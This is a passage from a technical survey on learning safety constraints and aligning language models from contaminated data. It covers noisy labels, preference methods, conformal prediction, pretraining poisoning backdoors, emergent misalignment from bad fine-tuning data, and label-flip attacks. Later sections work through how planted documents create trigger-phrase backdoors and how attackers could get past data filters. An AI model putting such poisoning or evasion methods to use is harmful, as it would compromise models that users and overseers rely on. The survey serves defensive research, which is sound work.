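In practice, a wrong guess may matter less than the theory suggests. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators stayed about as accurate across that range, and only one did worse when the assumed rate was too low. One reason is that some filters keep removing points until the data look normal, so a low assumed rate means more rounds with fewer removals in each. But these results are for estimating a mean, and for a safe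 set, a guess that is too low by a single demonstration can do far more harm, as in the triangle example.

Even when an estimate is accurate without knowledge of η, proving that it is accurate can be much harder. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study normally distributed data under Huber contamination, with η unknown but at most 5%. An efficient algorithm can estimate the mean with an error of order √(d/n) + η. But any region that reliably contains the true mean must have a width of order

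1/√ln(n/d) + 1/√ln(1/η).

With 100,000 clean demonstrations and ten features, the estimate's error is about 0.01 and the region's width is about 0.33, ignoring constants in both. The region must be this wide even though the data are clean, because the designer can't rule out contamination. Halving the width would take about 10¹⁷ demonstrations. Without a trustworthy bound on η, an engineer who sets a safety margin from such a region would have to make the margin many times larger than the likely error.

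## Adding unsafe examples, rankings and confidence estimates

A learner that sees only demonstrations marked safe can't tell a planted maneuver from a rare but legitimate one. People can help by labeling unsafe behavior, comparing trajectories or answering questions, though they also make mistakes. In the earlier example with eleven possible prohibitions, adding unsafe examples raised the limit on malicious errors from about 1% to 9.1%.

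### Labels on whole trajectories

Marking every unsafe step in a recording takes a lot of work. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no label at occasional checkpoints for whether a violation has occurred so far. It assumes that later good behavior can't undo a violation.

The method then works out which steps to blame. A neural network gives each step t a factor pₜ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far estimates the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. If the product drops from 0.9 to 0.09 as a car closes the gap ahead, that step has a factor of 0.1 and takes most of the blame. Taking −log pₜ as the cost of a step turns the product into a sum, which a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. The policy must satisfy

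E[ Σₜ −log pₜ ] ≤ −log q,

where q is the required share of acceptable trajectories, 0.9 in the main experiments.

This condition is stricter than requiring an average estimated probability of 0.9. A policy with an estimate of 0.95 on every trajectory has an average cost of 0.05, below the limit of 0.105. A policy with an estimate of 1 on 95% of its trajectories and 0.01 on the rest has about the same average probability, but its average cost is 0.23, so it fails. The difference comes from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Low and colleagues argue that label noise makes the estimates vary more, which widens the gap between these two quantities and makes the policy more cautious.

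They tested this by flipping labels at random, with 1,000 labeled trajectories per run. A trajectory counted as a violation if its true cost exceeded 25, a limit the learner never saw. These were the average costs of the learned policies:

| Task | No noise | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Ant running | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
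| Car running | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Reward was 7% to 37% lower at 20% noise than with clean labels, which fits the argument that noise makes policies more cautious. But noise did not make them reliably safer. At 20% noise, the average cost exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks, and the hopper exceeded it with only 5% of labels flipped. Results also varied widely between runs.

The lost reward may also come from label noise making the cost limit harder to meet. If 10% of labels are wrong, even an ideal estimator gives a perfectly safe trajectory a probability of only 0.9, which uses up the whole cost allowance. At 20% noise, no policy can meet the condition, so the optimizer only minimizes estimated cost. If the estimates are poor, that may not produce the safest behavior. More labels would improve the estimates. Under the earlier formula for random label noise, training at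 20% noise needs about 2.8 times as many labels as training with clean ones, but every run here used the same number.

Jensen's inequality protects against uncertain estimates but not against confidently wrong ones. If an annotator always approves tailgating in the rain, the estimator will give it a probability of being safe near 1, with little variation. Randomly flipped labels are easier to overcome because other labels on similar behavior contradict them.

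### Comparisons between trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two trajectories is safer than to judge each one separately. The usual model for such answers, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each trajectory τ a cost C(τ) and assumes that

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = sigmoid( C(τ₂) − C(τ₁) ).

The same model is commonly used to train language models, where preference labels are also noisy. Its drawback for safety is that a ranking doesn't show how bad the worst trajectories are. A robot that hits one obstacle is often about to hit more, so a few trajectories can have very high costs. A model that ranks trajectories correctly but underestimates those costs will also underestimate the average cost, which a soft constraint is meant to limit.

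*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) addresses this with a method called PbCRL. It uses safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, and sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. Training pushes the cost of unsafe trajectories above a positive margin, called the dead zone, instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. On a robot navigation task called Goal, with a cost limit of 20, PbCRL's policy had an average cost of 18.5, compared with 27.0 for a method that used the ordinary model.

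They then added errors to the preference labels and used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far the learned cost distribution was from the true one. This distance is roughly how far costs must move to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better. Block is a simulated driving task with a blocked road.

| Label noise | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, ordinary model | Block, PbCRL | Block, ordinary model |
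|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

In Goal, PbCRL's error more than doubles at 10% noise, and at 30% it is slightly higher than the ordinary model's. Li and colleagues attribute the milder effect in Block to the clear boundaries in driving, such as lane lines. They also say their method assumes noise-free feedback, and they leave robustness to noisy or adversarial feedback for future work.

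The distances don't show whether the noisy constraints would be too loose or too strict. With clean labels in Goal, the ordinary model's distance was 42.7 and its policy was unsafe, while a third method's distance was 68.1 and its policy was far too cautious, with a cost of only 8.2.

The Bradley–Terry formula may explain why noise is harmful here. If people repeatedly compare a safe trajectory with a terrible one and pick the wrong one a fraction η of the time, the cost difference that best fits their answers is ln((1−η)/η). That is 2.9 at 5% noise and 0.85 at 30%, no matter how terrible the second trajectory is. Noise therefore shrinks the large differences that the dead zone is meant to restore.

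PbCRL also adjusts the dead zone during training so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. Random labeling errors would usually make PbCRL more cautious. For example, if 5% of trajectories are unsafe and a random 10% of labels are wrong, people label 14% unsafe. But if annotators consistently label one kind of violation as safe, the labeled share falls and the adjustment loosens the constraint.

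### Sorting demonstrations into groups

A person can avoid comparing every pair of demonstrations by sorting them into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) treats each demonstration in a better group as preferable to every one in a worse group, so three groups of 60 provide 10,800 comparisons. The person also estimates the gaps between groups, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The method then searches for the most probable set of constraints and the penalty for breaking each one. Separate penalties let it represent hitting a pedestrian as much worse than brushing a branch.

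In one test, a simulated robot received a penalty for going beyond position 8. The method had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations and estimated this limit with a mean squared error of 0.07. The soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues had 200 demonstrations, some of which crossed the limit without being marked as violations. Its mean squared error was about 70, which corresponds to being about eight units off, because it tended to put the limit near the robot's starting position. The unmarked violations may have made the learned safe region much too small, but the test had no comparison with clean demonstrations to confirm this.

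Sorting errors may do less harm than errors in separate comparisons. Suppose there is one constraint, and a person sorts demonstrations into equally sized safe and unsafe groups but misplaces 10% of each. A comparison between the groups is wrong only if both demonstrations are misplaced, which happens 1% of the time. Both are correctly placed 81% of the time. The other 18% of comparisons are between two safe or two unsafe demonstrations, so they provide no information about the constraint. Correct comparisons therefore outnumber wrong ones by 81 to 1. If the person instead made each comparison separately and erred 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

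This calculation assumes that the bad group contains other examples of the same violation, because unsafe examples protect the learner only against the kinds of danger they show. If an attacker places a kind of violation in the good group that never appears in the bad group, all 100 comparisons with the bad group favor the planted behavior.

### A confidence level based on the amount of data

A learner can also estimate how sure it is of a constraint. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. For each trajectory, it estimates a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion, for the share of people who would call the trajectory safe. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. At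 90% confidence, the constraint uses the 10th percentile, so the true share is higher with 90% probability under the model.

In a simplified version where each similar demonstration counts as one vote for "safe", the 10th percentile after k votes is

0.1^(1/(k+1)).

The learner's confidence is 0.10 with no similar demonstrations, 0.32 with one and 0.81 with ten. Ten planted copies of a reckless drive raise it as much as ten genuine drives would, so it measures the amount of evidence and not whether the evidence is genuine. Collecting more data at the same contamination rate adds more bad copies and raises the learner's confidence in them.

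The method assumes that experts never err, which the same paper acknowledges is unrealistic. The stated confidence is therefore not valid if the demonstrations are contaminated. Even with clean demonstrations, the violation rate at 70% confidence fell below 30% in only four of five robot tasks.

The method also helps users decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the constraint is strict and the policy earns little reward, so users collect more until the reward is high enough. Bad demonstrations can make users stop too early, because they loosen the constraint, which raises the reward.

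### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, gives a stronger guarantee. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot that a person watches and stops when it first becomes unsafe. The system records the n states at which the person stops the robot, called error states, and then warns whenever the robot comes within a distance r of any of them.

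To set r, the method finds the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbor among the others and sorts these distances. For an allowed miss rate α, r is the kth smallest, where

k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 error states and α = 20%, r is the 21st smallest distance. If future error states come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the system warns in at least 80% of the runs that the person would stop, on average over possible datasets.

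The proof assumes that the recorded and future error states are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new state's distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the others. In a simulation, a quadcopter hit obstacles in 52% of its flights without the system. A version of the system trained on 25 unsafe flights prevented all collisions in 50 test flights.

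Only some kinds of contamination void the guarantee. The theorem does not cover bad labels, so the following cases are inferences from it.

- **Huber contamination.** If a fraction η of the error states is bad, the guarantee holds for the mixture, as it did for the scenario approach, so the miss rate for genuine errors is at most α/(1−η). For α = 20% and η = 5%, that is 21%.
- **Adversarial replacement.** Suppose five of the 25 error states occurred in rain, and an attacker overwrites all five with copies of one distant, harmless state. The copies are at distance zero from each other, so they take the five lowest ranks, and r falls to the 16th smallest of the other 20 distances. The guaranteed warning rate drops to 76% in dry weather, and there is no guarantee in rain. If rain accounts for 20% of future errors, the overall miss rate could reach 39%.
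- **A shared blind spot.** If the person never stops the robot for tailgating, the guarantee still holds, but it covers only the errors that this person would flag.

The full method also uses recorded safe states, and warns when the robot is close to error states compared with safe ones. Bad entries among the safe states can't raise the overall miss rate above α if the attacker chose them without seeing the error states, because calibrating r compensates for them, though this causes more false alarms. However, the guarantee is an average over all errors, so an attacker could plant "safe" states around one rare danger and make the system miss it every time while the overall miss rate stays below 20%.

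The guarantee also applies only to the policy the person watched. A robot that learns to avoid the warning region will make different errors, which the old error states may not represent.

### Requesting more demonstrations

A learner can ask for informative demonstrations instead of waiting for them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) models the constraint as a Gaussian process, which gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then picks a start and a goal for which the best permitted route should touch the boundary near that point, and asks for a demonstration between them. The demonstrator chooses the route, so nobody has to do anything unsafe. In simulations and on a robot arm, this method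 recovered constraints more accurately than random requests did.

These requests help fill gaps in the data but are poor at finding bad demonstrations. In a standard Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty at a point depends on where the data lie, not on their recorded values. A planted demonstration therefore lowers the uncertainty around it, which makes the algorithm less likely to request a demonstration nearby.

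Engineers could instead look for contamination by asking about regions that only a few demonstrations support. In the triangle example, they could check the reckless drive at (1, 1) by giving ten other drivers a task that rewards closeness and speed equally. Competent drivers would go to (1, 1) if it were safe, so if all ten stop at the triangle's long side, the original drive was probably unsafe.

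This check depends on who answers, because Qiu and colleagues assume that each response is locally optimal and obeys the true constraint. A reckless respondent would place the boundary inside the forbidden region, and an overcautious one would place it too far outside. The learner also chooses questions whose answers will change the constraint most, so a wrong answer can do more damage than a random error.

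Requesting labels at uncertain points has a similar weakness. TraCeS asks people to label the trajectories whose estimated cost is least certain. With 1,000 labels, the hopper's average cost was 18.0, compared with 31.1 when trajectories were selected at random. But uncertain cases are often close to the boundary, where people are probably most likely to err. The noise test flipped labels at the same rate everywhere, so it didn't test the effect of errors concentrated there.

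Asking several people helps only if their errors are independent. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If one such person answers five times from the same belief, the chance of a wrong majority stays at 10%. An attacker who planted the demonstration would confirm it, so the question should go to someone who had no part in supplying it.

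A second review of the existing data can also help. In the first section's example, a second annotator who has the same 5% error rate but makes independent mistakes would reduce the unsafe share from about 0.6% to about 0.03%. The second annotator would also discard another 5% of the safe demonstrations. If the second annotator misses the same violations as the first, the unsafe share hardly changes.

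## Language models trained on examples of safe behavior

Developers also use demonstrations to teach language models which requests to refuse. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

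### Refusals without an explicit safe set

In supervised fine-tuning, a typical safety demonstration is a harmful request followed by a refusal. As in behavior cloning, training lowers the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 to 2,048 safety examples. At every dataset size, models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on bare refusals.

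Developers can also use preference labels, which mark the better of two answers. One approach trains a reward model on the labels, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it computes the margin

h = log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ],

where π₀ is the model before this training. It then minimizes the average of ℓ(h) = −log sigmoid(βh), where β controls how far the model moves from π₀.

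These methods only make a model more likely to give some answers than others. They don't produce a learned safe set that an engineer could inspect or trim. On prompts unlike any demonstration, the model's behavior depends heavily on pretraining.

One bad demonstration can't remove a constraint from a language model, as it can from a convex-hull learner, because the language model's training loss is an average over all the examples. If 1% of the example answers to one kind of harmful request comply and the rest refuse, the loss is lowest when the model complies with such requests 1% of the time. This is still a problem if users can try repeatedly, since 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

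### A near-constant number of planted documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of pretraining poisoning up to that time. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. The researchers tested whether that percentage matters.

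The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

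The planted documents taught the models one narrow behavior: to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Such a hidden behavior is called a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured its success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

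They also tested a backdoor more relevant to safety, which made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests when the trigger phrase was present. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But every dataset had exactly as many correct refusals as planted examples, so planted examples always made up half of the examples with harmful requests. The experiment shows that adding harmless conversations barely weakens the attack, but it did not test whether adding thousands of refusals would weaken it.

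Anthropic cautions in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors, and the study didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter test.

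### When the contamination rate vanishes and the damage doesn't

Contamination models bound error in terms of η, the fraction of training data that is corrupted. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the dataset keeps growing, η goes to zero, and so should any error of order η or √η. The experiments don't contradict those bounds, which apply to error on clean data, where the attacker's phrase almost never occurs. Among documents that contain the phrase, the contamination rate is close to 100%, and adding more clean text doesn't lower it.

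The contaminated fraction, η, remains useful for predicting general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that, under smoothness conditions, the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly with the square of η, so a tenth of the contamination causes about a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the damage also grew as a power of η, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

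Defenses that are guaranteed to withstand a given number of bad examples don't require a value for η, but they are hard to use at this scale. The partition vote described earlier would need at least 500 separately trained models to withstand 250 added documents. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among them would leave 520 million each, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

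Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 planted examples marked by a particular user name. The examples were lists of numbers generated by a model that had been told to answer in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists without the name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were planted and disappeared when all of them were.

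Clarke and colleagues suggest that with planted data alone, the model associates German with the number task because the task and the name always appear together, whereas adding clean examples of the same task leads it to associate German with the name. The effect still requires a minimum number of planted examples. They found a smaller effect with examples of cheating on tasks, which came with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when all 970 examples involved cheating, and 15.7% of the time when only 20% did.

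### Unsafe examples in fine-tuning

Researchers have known for years that small amounts of bad fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. Newer studies measure how the damage grows with the share of unsafe examples. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, a mix of harmful ones and grade-school math problems.

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
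|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 41.1% |
| 10% | 16.2 | 39.9% |
| 30% | 57.3 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 71.3 | 37.1% |

Math accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tested only the intended task could miss the damage. Vaccine, an existing defense, reduced the harmful score at 10% to 5.4 but also cut math accuracy to about 23%.

Bad examples can also affect behavior on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and tested it on unrelated questions. It began giving malicious or unethical answers when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure computer code. An internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, a level at which no behavioral test showed a problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026)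 found misbehavior on unrelated questions consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it.

In constraint learning, the class of allowed sets limits how far a bad demonstration's influence can spread. Language models have no comparable limit, so training one on bad medical advice can also affect its behavior outside medicine.

The order of the data also matters much more for language models than for learners that fit all their data together. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers to unrelated questions. If such a learner were given all of these examples, 98% of its data would still be bad. But a few bad examples at the end of a language model's training might also undo earlier good ones.

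Most of these studies fix the dataset size, so the number and share of bad examples rise together. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) partly separates the two, using bad examples that look harmless but weaken refusals. In a set of 1,000 examples, raising the share of bad ones from 10% to 100% increased compliance with unsafe requests from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase above a 70% share. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 bad ones left compliance at 79% or more in all but one mixture. Compliance therefore seems to have been much higher with 1,000 bad examples out of 3,000 than with about 333 out of 1,000, although the share is the same.

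Adding correct refusals helps, but it can also cause contraction, where a language model refuses harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training cut an 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe compliance on one test from 11.5% to 2–3%, but raised its refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%. *DataRx* (2026) found a similar trade-off, and found that adding more safety examples sometimes made unsafe compliance rise again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

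### Preference labels that mislead without being wrong

A model can learn unsafe behavior even from correctly labeled preference pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check the safety of answers in two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs, because the labels mark the safer of the two answers, even when both are unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was unsafe in 6.6% of pairs, but the rejected answer was safe in 87.2%. Across the two datasets, only 11.8% of pairs (10,931 of 92,840) had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

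A ranking doesn't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, as in constraint learning from comparisons. Methods that correct flipped labels can't fix this, because a labeler can correctly prefer the less dangerous of two dangerous answers.

Accidental labeling errors also do harm. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of safety preference labels at random and found that ordinary DPO deteriorated markedly. The most robust method used a separate reward model that was not trained on the flipped labels. Far fewer errors are enough to do harm if they are concentrated in labels relevant to safety. In *SAFER* (2025), flipping 0.5% to 5% of the labels in this way substantially reduced the ability of two small reward models to judge safety, with little effect on their ability to judge ordinary chat.

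### Correcting the loss for random flips

If chance flips each preference label with a known probability η below one half, a corrected loss can cancel the effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace ℓ(h) with

[ (1−η) ℓ(h) − η ℓ(−h) ] / (1−2η).

An older method, conservative DPO, uses (1−η) ℓ(h) + η ℓ(−h) instead.

Suppose careful annotators would always prefer a certain refusal, and the model gives that preference a probability of 90%. Ordinary DPO's loss is then 0.105 for a correct label and 2.303 for a flipped one. If 40% of labels are flipped (η = 40%), the average loss is 0.98, but it would be only 0.67 if the model were 60% sure, so training on noisy labels makes the model less certain. Conservative DPO reduces certainty further, because its average loss is lowest at 52%. The corrected loss is −4.29 for a correct label and 6.70 for a flipped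 one, which average to 0.105, the same as with clean labels.

These large, opposite values cancel only with enough data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at η = 40%, robust DPO needs about 25 times as many examples as DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in the earlier formula for random label noise. The corrected loss also makes it dangerous to overestimate η, because on pairs where careful annotators always agree, the model could then lower the average loss without limit by becoming ever more confident. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune η on held-out data.

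In one test, a small model, GPT-2 Large, learned to write positive film reviews from preference data with 40% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Robust DPO also did best on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. Win rate there measures how often a model's answers beat the preferred answers in the data. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

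Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that correcting at the level of whole answers is too coarse, because a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a preferred one can contain errors. Their method gives less weight to tokens that look corrupted. Their analysis lets the chance of a reversed label vary between pairs, so pairs of similar quality can be mislabeled more often. In tests with various kinds of label noise on the same Anthropic collection and one other, the method outperformed earlier ones that treat all tokens in an answer alike.

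### Flips chosen by an adversary

Robust DPO's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. *SquareχPO* (2025) handles Huber contamination of the labels, a stronger form of corruption than random flipping.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, let an adversary flip any K of N labels. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose flips could affect training most. If ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes a prompt and its answer, the score of a pair is

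β ‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖.

Swapping the two answers doesn't change this score, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. Unlike the trimmed losses described earlier, Trim-K isn't designed to find the bad examples.

Yang and colleagues bound the error in the training gradient to order K/N. But the simplest version of this bound is never smaller than the largest error that K flipped labels could cause in ordinary DPO, so it doesn't prove that trimming helps. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attack concentrated on high-scoring pairs. In safety data, those pairs may be the clearest examples, such as a full refusal paired with full compliance, so removing them could weaken the safety training. The theory covers only policies that are linear in fixed features before normalization, and the tests outside that setting used small models.

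An adversary may also change the answers themselves. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows arbitrary corruption of a fraction η of the pairs. Its method finds a set of plausible reward models, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward across that set. If one answer scores 8 under one plausible model and 2 under another, while a second answer scores 5 and 4, the method selects the second because its lowest score is higher. Planted comparisons that make a bad answer look good under only one plausible model are therefore not enough to get it selected.

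*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) notes that the lower bounds from offline reinforcement learning can be adapted to preference data. The bound covered earlier was of order dHη, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps and η the contamination rate. If it applies unchanged to a model with 4,000 features that gives one answer per prompt, a contamination rate of 0.025% is enough to make any worst-case guarantee meaningless, ignoring constants. The newest extension of this theory, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), covers several interacting agents.

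### Filtering fine-tuning data

Filters for fine-tuning data depend on bad examples being identifiable by some property, such as their content or their effect on the model. Moderation tools classify each example by its content. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) instead traces a model's unsafe answers back to the training examples that influenced them most.

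Newer tests use ordinary instruction data with no planted examples. *DataShield* (June 2026) removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples. Filters that used a model's internal representations preserved safety best, but the results depended heavily on the model. Training on the unfiltered Alpaca dataset did little damage to Llama3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. Another paper with the same short title, *DataShield* (July 2026), warns that an example that looks low-risk for one model may still weaken another's safety, so it combines risk estimates from several models.

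*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts which examples in a dataset will cause misalignment and removes them before training. When four models were trained on UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, this filter led to the smallest increase in misalignment in every model, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. In one comparison, training on a random half of the data increased misalignment more than training on all of it, so a smaller dataset is not necessarily safer.

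Deliberately planted examples are harder to find. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters tested found none of the 100 examples planted among 5,040 harmless ones, because the planted examples looked like ordinary training data. Based on the results of Clarke and colleagues, an engineer who tests a suspicious batch by training a language model on it alone may see no effect, even though the same batch creates a backdoor when combined with the clean data. Constraint learners don't have this problem.

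Filtering pretraining data also produces many false alarms. The largest model's 260 billion training tokens would fill about 155 million documents of the same length as the planted ones. A filter that caught 90% of 250 planted documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag 225 planted documents and about 155,000 harmless ones. An attacker who expected this filter could plant 2,500 documents, and about 250 would get through.
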